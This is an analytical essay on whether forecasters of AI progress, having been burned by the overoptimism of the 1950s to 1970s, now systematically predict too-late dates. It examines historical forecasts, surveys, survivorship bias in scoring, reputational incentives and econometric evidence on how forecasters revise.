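# Do forecasters underestimate AI progress? Past overoptimism, exponential growth and the forecasting record

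## The argument and what would count as evidence for it

In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, estimated a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). A Google DeepMind system reached that level in July 2025, when the Olympiad's coordinators gave its solutions 35 of 42 points (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025).

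Forecasts of AI progress come from surveys of researchers, from tournaments and online platforms where people assign probabilities to stated events, and from models that extend measured trends. Forecasting AI is about as old as the field itself, and several of the field's founders in the 1950s and 1960s expected machines of general human ability within a few decades. No such machines arrived. The Olympiad forecast, by contrast, underestimated progress. One explanation is that the early failures embarrassed forecasters, who then kept discounting bold predictions after the pace of progress had changed. The argument has the following steps.

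1. Early forecasts of human-level AI named dates that were too early.
2. Forecasters learned from this to discount claims of rapid progress.
3. They learned the discount during decades in which progress was slow.
4. Progress now compounds, or even accelerates.
5. The old discount is therefore too large, and forecasts now tend to be too late.

Each step of the argument could be wrong even if the others are right. The historical claim is broadly correct, but some of its details are less certain. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many old predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, found real overoptimism between 1956 and 1973 but also found that later writers commonly exaggerate it. Grace pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were not especially optimistic, since almost three quarters of their predictions were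 too far ahead to have been proved wrong by then.

Only some forecasters seem to have learned from this to discount optimistic predictions. Muehlhauser's impression is that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failure. He had also encountered the view that the field's record of hype is a reason to expect today's projections to be overoptimistic. But AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* describes researchers who kept predicting the end of whole professions and the imminent arrival of self-driving cars. If that description is right, some of the people closest to the technology never learned to discount such predictions.

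A discount can also be right when people learn it and wrong later. The essay *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* makes a similar point. It grants that conservative instincts may have favoured distant dates ten or even five years ago, but doubts that they still do. The argument works only if forecasters kept the old discount as the evidence came in, and they have not kept all of it. Over the past five years, expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence have moved from mid-century toward the near term, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers then checked and revised. The question is therefore whether forecasters have revised too little.

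For evidence of compounding, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* cites the length of task that AI systems can reliably complete, which doubles every five to seven months on a simple extrapolation. It also reports that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania read the same data as an S-curve about to flatten. A reader replying to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects more generally that extrapolation is unreliable without an understanding of what drives and limits growth. Extending the growth of a company like Tesla from its fastest years, for example, would imply that it will one day make up the whole world economy. The objection applies to forecasts of the 2030s, but it is much weaker against the claim that forecasters have so far predicted progress too late, which requires only that progress compounded over the period they were forecasting.

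Even if the last step holds and forecasts do tend to be too late, overcorrection, meaning an adjustment for past errors so large that the new errors run the opposite way, is only one possible cause. The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered another in an interview with the Academy of Achievement. He said that people who think a technology is a hundred years off may be right at today's rate of progress, but that the rate itself is rising, so the hundred years' worth of progress will take 25. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* calls the failure to account for this acceleration "exponential blindness". It could make forecasts too late even if forecasters were not reacting to the overoptimism of the 1960s.

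If people misjudge compound growth, the error should appear for any compounding quantity and among people who know nothing of AI's history. If they are overcorrecting for past overoptimism about AI, the overcorrection should be strongest among those who know that history, and they should mention it when they explain their forecasts. Participants in the tournament that produced the Olympiad forecast overestimated progress in climate technology while underestimating it in AI, so general caution about new technology cannot explain their errors. A discount applied only to AI could explain them, but so could unusually fast progress in AI.

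### Terms

*Bias* is an average error in one direction. *Scatter* is the spread of errors on both sides, and a forecaster's errors can scatter widely without bias. Telling them apart takes a lot of data. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the year's best scores on five benchmarks with the predictions of 421 people. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was too low by 20, 12.6 and 0.7 points on three and too high by 7.1 on the fourth. On average, it was about 6.6 points too low. The standard error of that average, a measure of how far chance alone could move it, is about 6 points. These four results would be unremarkable whether a forecaster had no bias or guessed 13 points too low on average.

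Forecasts that attach probabilities to dates can also be checked for bias. If forecasters give dates by which events are 50% likely, about half the events should happen by those dates. For dates given at 90%, about one event in ten should not have happened by then. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts and finds only one miss among the events they had thought 90% likely by the time the article was written, which was AI beating humans at the video game Angry Birds. This is good evidence that the experts' 90% dates were not too early, but they could still have been too late, because dates set much too far in the future would pass this check even more easily.

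A *date error* is the difference between when an event was forecast and when it happened. Experts in 2022 expected Olympiad gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, so their date was five years too late. A *level error* is the difference between the forecast and actual values of a quantity on a fixed date. Forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, so the forecast was $14.4 billion too low. "Too early" and "too late" are safer words for dates than "optimistic" and "pessimistic", since the same date may come from someone who hopes for a machine or someone who dreads it.

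Growth is *exponential* when the doubling time stays constant, which is also how *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the word. Growth is *accelerating*, or super-exponential, when the doubling time shrinks. The table shows one quantity of each kind. Both start at 1 and first double after 12 months, but each doubling of the accelerating quantity takes three quarters as long as the one before.

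| Doubling | Value reached | Exponential growth: month | Accelerating growth: month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 4 | 24 | 21 |
| Third | 8 | 36 | about 28 |
| Fourth | 16 | 48 | about 33 |

In general, if the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the last (with r below 1), doubling number n arrives after T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months, against nT months for exponential growth. With T = 12 and r = 3/4, the first expression never reaches 48, so the accelerating quantity would pass every finite value before the exponential one had doubled four times. No real quantity can do that, so the pattern must eventually break, but the formula doesn't show when. Early on, the two columns are also hard to tell apart in noisy data, since they differ by only three months at the second doubling.

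Much of the current dispute concerns the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that METR grades a task by how long a human expert would need for it. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time of the 50% horizon during 2025 at roughly three and a half months. That looks like acceleration compared with the longer trend of five to seven months, but a single year holds only three or four such doublings, and Redwood Research calls the measurement behind the large jump at the start of 2026 unreliable.

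*Superforecasters* earn the title through their forecasting results. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes them as about 1.5% of volunteers who were already interested enough to enter forecasting tournaments. Organisers rate each forecaster with a Brier score. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no questions, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% and scored 0.95, while the subject experts in the same tournament gave 8.6% and scored 0.84. Had no system won gold, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

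### What a fair test needs

The forecasts must be on record before the outcome is known, because people misremember what they expected. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, noted that respondents expected many of the listed milestones within ten years, so events would in time show how reliable the respondents were. Cotra wrote down her predictions for 2026 on January 14. With ten months of the year left, she judged those on software engineering "much too conservative". Her judgment carries weight because she could not quietly revise the numbers.

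There must also be many questions, because a forecast is a probability but each question resolves only as yes or no. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, give the example of telling a sound 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. By the usual rule of two standard errors, that takes 80 to 100 independent questions. In AI, independence is harder to achieve than a large number of questions, since one strong new model can raise the scores on every benchmark at once. Five questions whose errors correlate with one another at 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.7 independent questions. Epoch AI observes that scores on its five benchmarks are quite correlated.

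The forecasts used as evidence must have settled outcomes, so they cannot yet include forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, the question people care about most. Sarma and colleagues list resolved forecasts among the things the field lacks, and note that different framings of a single definition can move survey dates by ten to fifteen years. A forecast of human-level AI can be shown to be too early once its date passes, but it cannot be shown to be too late until human-level AI arrives. Until then, the record of failed dates can contain only dates that were too early, whichever way forecasters leaned. Anyone who learns caution from that record is relying on a sample that leaves out the opposite mistake. Evidence that forecasts were too late has to come from nearer events, such as test scores and revenues.

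Finally, neither the forecasters nor the questions may be chosen by how they turned out. Superforecasters meet this condition because they were selected on their results in earlier contests. The people in Epoch AI's analysis volunteered, mostly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their fairly accurate forecasts of test scores are therefore little evidence of how well forecasters with other views would do. Choosing questions by their outcomes is just as damaging. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade" and supports this with a few contests and surveys in which it did. When critics called the record of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, close to chance on yes-or-no AI questions, Metaculus replied that the verdict depended on a small subset of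 them. Metaculus was defending its own product, but it was right that such a verdict requires the full list of questions.

A full list of questions can also mislead if most of them are about rare events. A rule of always predicting no change did well against individual participants in the 2022 tournament, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters who lean towards "no" will look accurate on such a list whatever their skill. Their bias would show only on questions where change was a serious possibility.

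### How much one surprise proves

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 2% chance happen 2% of the time. If a calibrated forecaster gives 2% to each of a hundred independent events, two should happen on average, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A critic who searches the list afterwards will therefore probably find an embarrassing case. If none of several hundred such events happened, that would be a sign that the forecaster's probabilities were too high.

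The Olympiad result is still some evidence. Suppose the alternative to perfect calibration is that AI events to which superforecasters give a 2.3% chance happen 20% of the time. A single occurrence is nearly nine times as likely under this alternative, so anyone who had picked the question in advance should become considerably more confident in the alternative. But people mostly pick the question now, when they already know the answer, and this weakens the evidence.

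Repeated surprises are stronger evidence if the forecaster had a chance to adjust between them. A calibrated forecaster's revisions should not keep going the same way, because the forecaster should already have made any revision that was predictable. In the Redwood Research post, two models performed well above the author's expectations. He thought this was only a modest reason to change his views, since some releases will be larger jumps than others. The next model also exceeded his expectations, even though he had already taken the first two into account. Surprises that arrive together are weaker evidence. Four independent events with a 10% chance each would all occur once in ten thousand trials, but if all four depend on the same advance in language models, they may all occur as often as once in ten.

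## Early forecasts of human-level AI and how researchers responded to their failure

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, made four predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that later writers still cite as examples of early overconfidence. Simon presented the predictions at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that psychologists would by then express most of their theories as computer programs or as statements about such programs.

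The chess prediction is the easiest of the four to check. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out. The forecast date was thirty years too early, and the task took four times as long as the forecast allowed. Simon gave no date for machines that could handle the full range of problems open to the human mind, saying only that they would come in "a visible future".

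Simon told his audience that successful programs of this kind were still very few. One proved theorems, another played a fair game of checkers, and a computer in Illinois composed music. He assumed that a method which worked on such problems would soon work on much harder ones. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) gives a reason why chess mattered so much to these researchers. According to a later account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, they believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do almost nothing else, so even a correct date for chess would have been a poor guide to the date of human-level AI.

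### Simon, Minsky and Good on general intelligence

In his most quoted forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually read this as a prediction of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that reading, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

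The context weakens the usual reading but does not rule it out. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can have it even where machines are better at everything. If a machine did accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and repairs twice as fast, an employer with too few machines would still leave the repairs to people. Simon may have meant his sentence literally, in which case he was wrong, or he may have had something less than human-level AI in mind.

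Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, said cautiously in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within the lifetime of his generation. He was 33 then and died in 2016. By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline for that forecast fell between 1992 and 1997.

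The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecasts over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year in which machines would begin to design better machines and science would advance explosively. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. The events in the 1962 and 1970 forecasts are similar enough to compare. The first was 16 years away when he made the forecast, and the second was 24 years away. He still revised too little, since no such machine existed in 2004, the end of his range.

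The most extreme forecast from this period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting, within three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky vehemently denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. The article's author, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the Stanford robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

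Minsky later said that his real view in 1970 had been that of John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, who thought that an intelligent system might take anything from four to four hundred years. The earliest remark of this kind by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find was from 1977. But in a letter from Stanford University (1972), McCarthy wrote that the goal might take five years or five hundred, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. The letter shows that this view was in circulation by 1972, though it does not prove that Minsky held it in 1970.

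Other researchers doubted the optimists' short timelines at the time. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, debated McCarthy in 1961 and said he was "not at all converted". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the methods then in use. Muehlhauser, writing with hindsight, judges it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that people tend to extrapolate along a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so most prophecies are "far too conservative". Yet in the same article he placed machines smarter than people a long way in the future, if they ever came. He thought that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, which would be very difficult to invent. A forecaster can therefore expect exponential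 growth and still predict a distant date if progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

A few famous statements are a poor sample of what a whole field believes. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. The earliest known survey is therefore valuable. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported how long 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence thought it would take to build computing systems with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50 years (the total exceeds 100% due to rounding).

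Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, presented these dates only as samples of opinion. He wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the rate of development. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether he ran the poll himself, but Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found in the archives that Michie had given the same questionnaire, with a scale from five to fifty years, to participants in a conference he organised at Lake Como in June 1972.

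AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, takes the poll as evidence that researchers did not keep making the same overoptimistic prediction. Grace, who made the case for the group, noted that the computer scientists polled in 1972 gave a median answer of about fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys, although they had seen far fewer decades of failure. Grace also noted that 63 people answered the question, whereas the main collection of published forecasts holds only eleven others from before 1980, so if the two sources disagree, the published forecasts are the exceptions.

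That argument dates from 2015, when the fifty-year answers could still have come true. The fifty years ended in 2022 without a human-level system, so about 59% of the respondents gave dates that were too early. The scale was coarse, so some who chose fifty years may have meant forty or sixty, but a majority that was too early still suggests some overoptimism. The errors were still much smaller than the founders'. If human-level AI arrived in 2040, the fifty-year answer would have been almost three quarters of the actual wait, compared with one quarter for the chess prediction.

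The survey also doesn't show whether most researchers had ever shared the founders' optimism. Muehlhauser knows of no earlier poll, and of no later one until 2005. By 1972, sixteen years had passed since the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, and researchers had had time to find out how hard the problems were. Their long forecasts could reflect what they had learned in those years or a caution that most of them had always held. This matters for the claim that forecasters overcorrected, because people who had never been optimistic had no errors of their own to correct, although they could still have learned from other people's.

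*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) suggests a similar mood. The researchers asked AI experts when particular products would reach the market, and in their summary they described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought.

### The claim that AI is always twenty years away

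According to a popular account, researchers have promised since the 1950s that human-level AI is about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a database that researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled from the literature. Of its 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

To compare the predictions, Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint. If a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and if a source pooled several experts, he used the median prediction. Some forecasters gave dates only for partial or superintelligent AI, and he kept those dates unchanged. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the forecaster meant a range or an end date. Reducing predictions to single years discards the forecasters' uncertainty. McCarthy's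 estimate of five to five hundred years, for example, would become 252 years, which doesn't represent what he thought.

The predicted dates varied widely, commonly by fifty years. Still, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell 16 to 25 years after the forecaster made them, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala treated this clustering as weak evidence that experts prefer dates in that range. Such a date is close enough to make the work seem important, but nobody can refute it soon.

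They found no support for another popular explanation, the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that experts expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The paper also concluded that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but that conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet column used to identify experts almost certainly recorded how each forecaster had reached a date. Good and Ray Kurzweil, among others, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, acknowledged the error. Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's field. The groups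 differ a good deal, though he warned that the data were extremely sparse.

| Forecasters | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI researchers gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead for human-level AI only half as often as people working specifically on general intelligence, who presumably chose that work partly because they thought it could succeed soon. The habit of predicting AI in about twenty years therefore seems much weaker in the field at large than in that group.

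The sample is also a poor basis for claims about sixty years of forecasting. Muehlhauser sorted a version of the collection with 65 forecasts and found that three groups supplied about 70% of them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Because the interviews cover only two years, they cannot show that anyone repeated a mistake over decades. The people who assembled the collection also had ties to the same futurist circle, and Muehlhauser suspects that searching other networks would have turned up quite different forecasts. The collection also includes an entry for Darrach, although the AI researchers he wrote about accused him of inventing quotations.

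### How the field responded

The collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extended trends in computer power to the point where machines would match the estimated computing power of the human brain. If researchers had kept promising human-level AI in twenty years, the collection should contain many such promises from this period.

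Muehlhauser relies mainly on histories of the field for his view that the early failures helped to silence talk of human-level AI after about 1973. Daniel Crevier wrote in his 1993 history that older researchers realised during the 1970s that their schedule "had been way ahead of reality". When enthusiasm returned in the 1980s, some of these researchers warned younger colleagues against claiming too much. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who also wrote a history, recalled that the field turned in the 1970s from general problem solvers to programs with specialised expertise, partly because general intelligence had proved very hard. Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory growing explosively when he arrived in 1974, but by the time he became a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had failed to extend to larger problems.

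These accounts agree, which is some evidence that they are accurate. But they come from few witnesses, and most are recollections from a decade or more later, when everyone knew that the early forecasts had failed. Powell also points out that insiders wrote the earliest histories, including Crevier's, and tended to celebrate the field's pioneers. That tendency may have favored a story in which the pioneers grew wiser.

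Funding may also explain the silence. Historians call periods when AI funding and interest fell sharply "AI winters", and many date the first to about 1973. At that time the American defence research agency DARPA was cutting its AI funding, and in Britain a critical report by James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Researchers who depended on such funders had a reason to stop talking about human-level machines, whatever they privately expected. Powell argues that funding worries helped shape what the scientists at Lake Como said in public, including their claim that it was too early to speculate about the social effects of AI.

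The funding explanation has its own difficulty, because the AI winter did not affect funding equally everywhere. Nilsson called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", since the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Powell considers the label "AI winter" simplistic. Funders seem to have changed the kind of work they wanted, which could have discouraged long-range forecasts even without a general collapse in funding. The histories don't let us separate this effect from a real change of mind among researchers.

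The AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about commercial products rather than human-level AI. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser says the evidence on what drove the excitement is mixed, but he thinks it was chiefly these products. Crevier recalled that general AI still seemed many years away. The disappointment that followed is therefore evidence of overoptimism in selling AI, but only weak evidence about forecasts of human-level machines.

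The best contemporary evidence that researchers remembered their earlier failures comes from a panel discussion that senior AI scientists held in 1984, while the industry was still booming. The panelists introduced the term "AI winter" and urged colleagues to remember the field's earlier overoptimistic predictions. Drew McDermott, who chaired the panel, described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were again too high and would end in disaster, and McDermott wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public. This is direct testimony that past failure made experienced researchers more careful about what they promised. It does not show how far any of them had moved their own predicted dates for human-level AI, or whether they had moved them too far.

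## How correcting for past failures can go too far

When a predicted date turns out to be too early, it usually makes sense to predict a later one. How much later it should be depends on whether the causes of the original error still apply, and a forecaster may have no good way to find out.

### A discount learned under old conditions

Suppose a research manager finds that each of ten finished projects took three times as long as its team had forecast. A new team estimates 5 years for the next project, so the manager triples that and plans for 15. If the new project is like the old ones, it will take 15 years, and the correction has removed an error of 10 years. But the new team may have better tools than its predecessors, or may have learned from their overruns and made a realistic estimate. If 5 years is now right, the manager's forecast is 10 years too long.

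The discount can be worth using even if it isn't exactly right. Suppose projects now take m times as long as their teams forecast, with m between 1 and 3. If a team estimates r years, the project takes mr years, so the team's estimate is (m − 1)r years too short and the manager's tripled estimate is (3 − m)r years too long. These errors are equal when m is 2. If m is between 2 and 3, the tripled estimate overcorrects but is still closer than the team's. If m is less than 2, the manager would do better to leave the estimate alone. By the same reasoning, multiplying by any factor k above 1 helps as long as m is greater than (k + 1)/2.

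A manager who learns only from finished projects will notice the change slowly. If the next five teams all forecast correctly, the average overrun across the fifteen projects is still a factor of 2.3, and bringing it down to 2 takes ten correct forecasts in a row. Giving more weight to recent projects would speed this up, but then the manager could see two or three lucky projects and drop a discount that was still needed.

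Professional economists show a similar slow adjustment. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) compared forecasts from two long-running American surveys with what later happened. For most quantities, such as GDP growth and unemployment, the average forecast was not clearly too high or too low over the whole period. The main exception was interest rates, where average forecasts were 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points too high, probably because rates kept falling over the decades and forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. These economists saw the actual rates every quarter, while people who forecast human-level AI get no such feedback.

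A discount can also go too far when the researcher and the reader both apply it. A researcher who privately expects a result in 5 years may remember earlier embarrassments and publish an estimate of 15. A reader who remembers them too may then triple the published figure to 45. Muehlhauser found signs of both habits in the history of AI. Discounting twice isn't always a mistake, though. I. J. Good's revised date for machines that outdo people was still too early, so a reader would have been right to push it back further.

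### Scoring forecasts before the event

Before an event happens, only forecasts that named too early a date can fail, so even an unbiased group can look overoptimistic. Suppose 80 people forecast in year 0 when a machine will first exist. Ten of them name year 5, ten name year 15, and so on up to year 75. The machine arrives in year 40, which is also the group's average forecast, so half the dates are too early and half are too late. But an auditor who checks the record in year 30 finds 30 failed forecasts, all of them too early.

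| Year named | Forecasts | Auditor's verdict in year 30 | Verdict after year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 15 or 25 | 30 | Too early | Too early |
| 35 | 10 | Still open | Too early |
| 45, 55, 65 or 75 | 40 | Still open | Too late |

The auditor can score 30 forecasts, and all 30 were too early. But an auditor would find the same 100% failure rate in any group with at least one date before year 30, even if most of the group's dates were far too late, so the result doesn't show that the field as a whole is overoptimistic.

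Acting on the conclusion makes the remaining forecasts less accurate. The failed forecasts had an average date of year 15. By year 30 the wait has lasted twice that long, so the auditor might double the dates of the 50 forecasts still open. Their average date is year 55, which is already 15 years too late. Doubling moves it to year 110, which is 70 years too late.

The failed forecasts do show that the machine did not arrive in the first thirty years, so everyone should drop the earliest dates. A better measure of bias is the share of all forecasts, including the open ones, that have failed. In year 30 that share is 30 out of 80, which is unremarkable. If the machine had still not arrived in year 70, the share would be 70 out of 80, and the auditor could fairly say that the group had tended to predict dates that were too early. Medical researchers who measure how long patients survive also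 count those who are still alive, because almost any treatment would look disastrous if they counted only patients who had already died.

Unlike a list of famous failed predictions, the 1972 poll of computer scientists passes this test because it recorded every respondent's answer, including predictions whose dates haven't arrived yet. Nobody knows how many predictions the compiler of such a list left out, or how many of those can't be judged yet.

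### Reputation

Forecasters may also name late dates because they expect more blame for a date that proves too early than for one that proves too late. Anyone can quote a failed prediction of human-level AI for 2035 against the person who made it, but the whole profession shares the blame if the technology arrives when almost nobody expected it.

Suppose each year by which a forecast is too early damages a forecaster's reputation three times as much as each year by which it is too late. Making the forecast one year later then avoids three units of damage if the event is still to come, and adds one unit if it has already happened. She therefore minimizes the expected damage by publishing the date by which she thinks the event is 75% likely to have happened. If she privately puts the chance at 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060, she will publish 2060. That is twenty years later than her median estimate,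 although she has made no error of judgment.

The science writer Arthur C. Clarke thought he had seen a case in which wrongly dismissing a technology did little harm to an expert's career. He described it in a 1962 chapter that *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints. In 1936 a reviewer in *Nature* dismissed a book on rockets and space travel as "essentially impracticable". The review's initials matched those of the astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley. Twenty years later Woolley became Astronomer Royal and told the press that space travel was "utter bilge". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik the next year, and newspapers reminded him of the remark. He still became a leading member of the committee that advised the British government on space research. This is a single case, told by someone who had campaigned for space flight and enjoyed the story.

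AI researchers had reason to worry about seeming too enthusiastic. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". But in a 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser found, Patrick Winston recalled that when funding was scarce, AI researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Two scientists who privately agree may therefore publish different forecasts if one is seeking a grant and the other wants the respect of other departments.

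Economists have studied a related incentive, the wish to stay close to other forecasters. In the simplest case, a forecaster publishes a weighted average of her own estimate and the group's. If she expects an event in 2040, the group expects it in 2060 and she weights them equally, she publishes 2050. This kind of herding makes forecasts too late only if the group's forecast is already too late. Among enthusiasts, it would make a cautious person's forecast earlier. But herding can help an outdated discount survive, because people with new evidence only partly reflect it in the forecasts they publish, so the published average moves less than it should.

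Competition can have the opposite effect. Bordalo and colleagues cite work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen on contests in which only the most accurate forecaster wins. A contestant who agrees with everyone else is unlikely to win alone, so contestants give too much weight to information that others don't have.

### How professional forecasters revise

Economic forecasters publish new estimates of the same quantity every few months and learn the answer soon afterwards. This makes it possible to test whether their revisions are too small or too large. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used a regression that relates the error in a forecast to the latest change in it:

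x(t+h) − F(t) = β₀ + β₁ [F(t) − F(t−1)] + ε

Here x(t+h) is the actual value at the later date t+h. F(t) is the group's average forecast of that value made at time t, and F(t−1) is its forecast of the same value made one period earlier. The left side is the forecast error, and the term in square brackets is the revision. The constant β₀ is any average error unrelated to revisions, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

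The sign of β₁ shows whether forecasters revised too little or too much. If β₁ is positive, actual values tend to exceed the forecast after an upward revision and fall short of it after a downward one, so forecasters underreacted to the news. If it is negative, the pattern reverses and they overreacted. If it is zero, the size of a revision does not help predict the error that follows.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found underreaction in average forecasts. For one measure of American inflation, β₁ was about 1.2. Ignoring the constant, this implies that if the average forecast of next year's inflation rises from 2% to 3%, inflation will be about 4.2%, so the forecast rose less than half as much as it should have. Coefficients for other quantities were smaller, with an average close to 0.7 across 13 of them. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* reports the same pattern for unemployment and inflation.

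Coibion and Gorodnichenko did not conclude that the forecasters were irrational. If forecasters each see only part of the news, or see it with a lot of noise, they will sensibly discount it, and the average forecast will move too slowly.

Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on 22 series of forecasts. For the group's average forecast, β₁ was positive in 17 series, which indicates underreaction. When they pooled individual forecasters and compared each person's errors with that person's own revisions, β₁ was negative in 14 series, which indicates overreaction.

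Both results can hold at once, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a group of forecasters expects no change in some quantity, and each then receives a private signal of how it will change. The signals are so noisy that when a forecaster sees a rise of 12, the actual rise averages only 4, so forecasters should predict a third of the change they see. But these forecasters predict half, so one who sees 12 predicts 6, which is too high by 2 on average. The average error is −2 after a revision of 6, so the individual coefficient is −1/3.

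Now suppose the quantity actually rises by 12. The private indications scatter around 12, and with many forecasters the noise cancels out, so the average indication is 12 and the average forecast is 6. This time the error is +6 after a revision of 6, so the group's coefficient is +1. Anyone who could see all the indications would have known that the rise was close to 12. But each forecaster saw only one, and even an exaggerated response to one noisy indication was smaller than the right response to all of them.

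The finding about individuals is less well supported than the one about averages. Bordalo and colleagues found that individuals underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Fuhrer found that individuals significantly underreact in general. He used one of the surveys that Bordalo and colleagues had used, a survey of American consumers, and a survey run by the European Central Bank.

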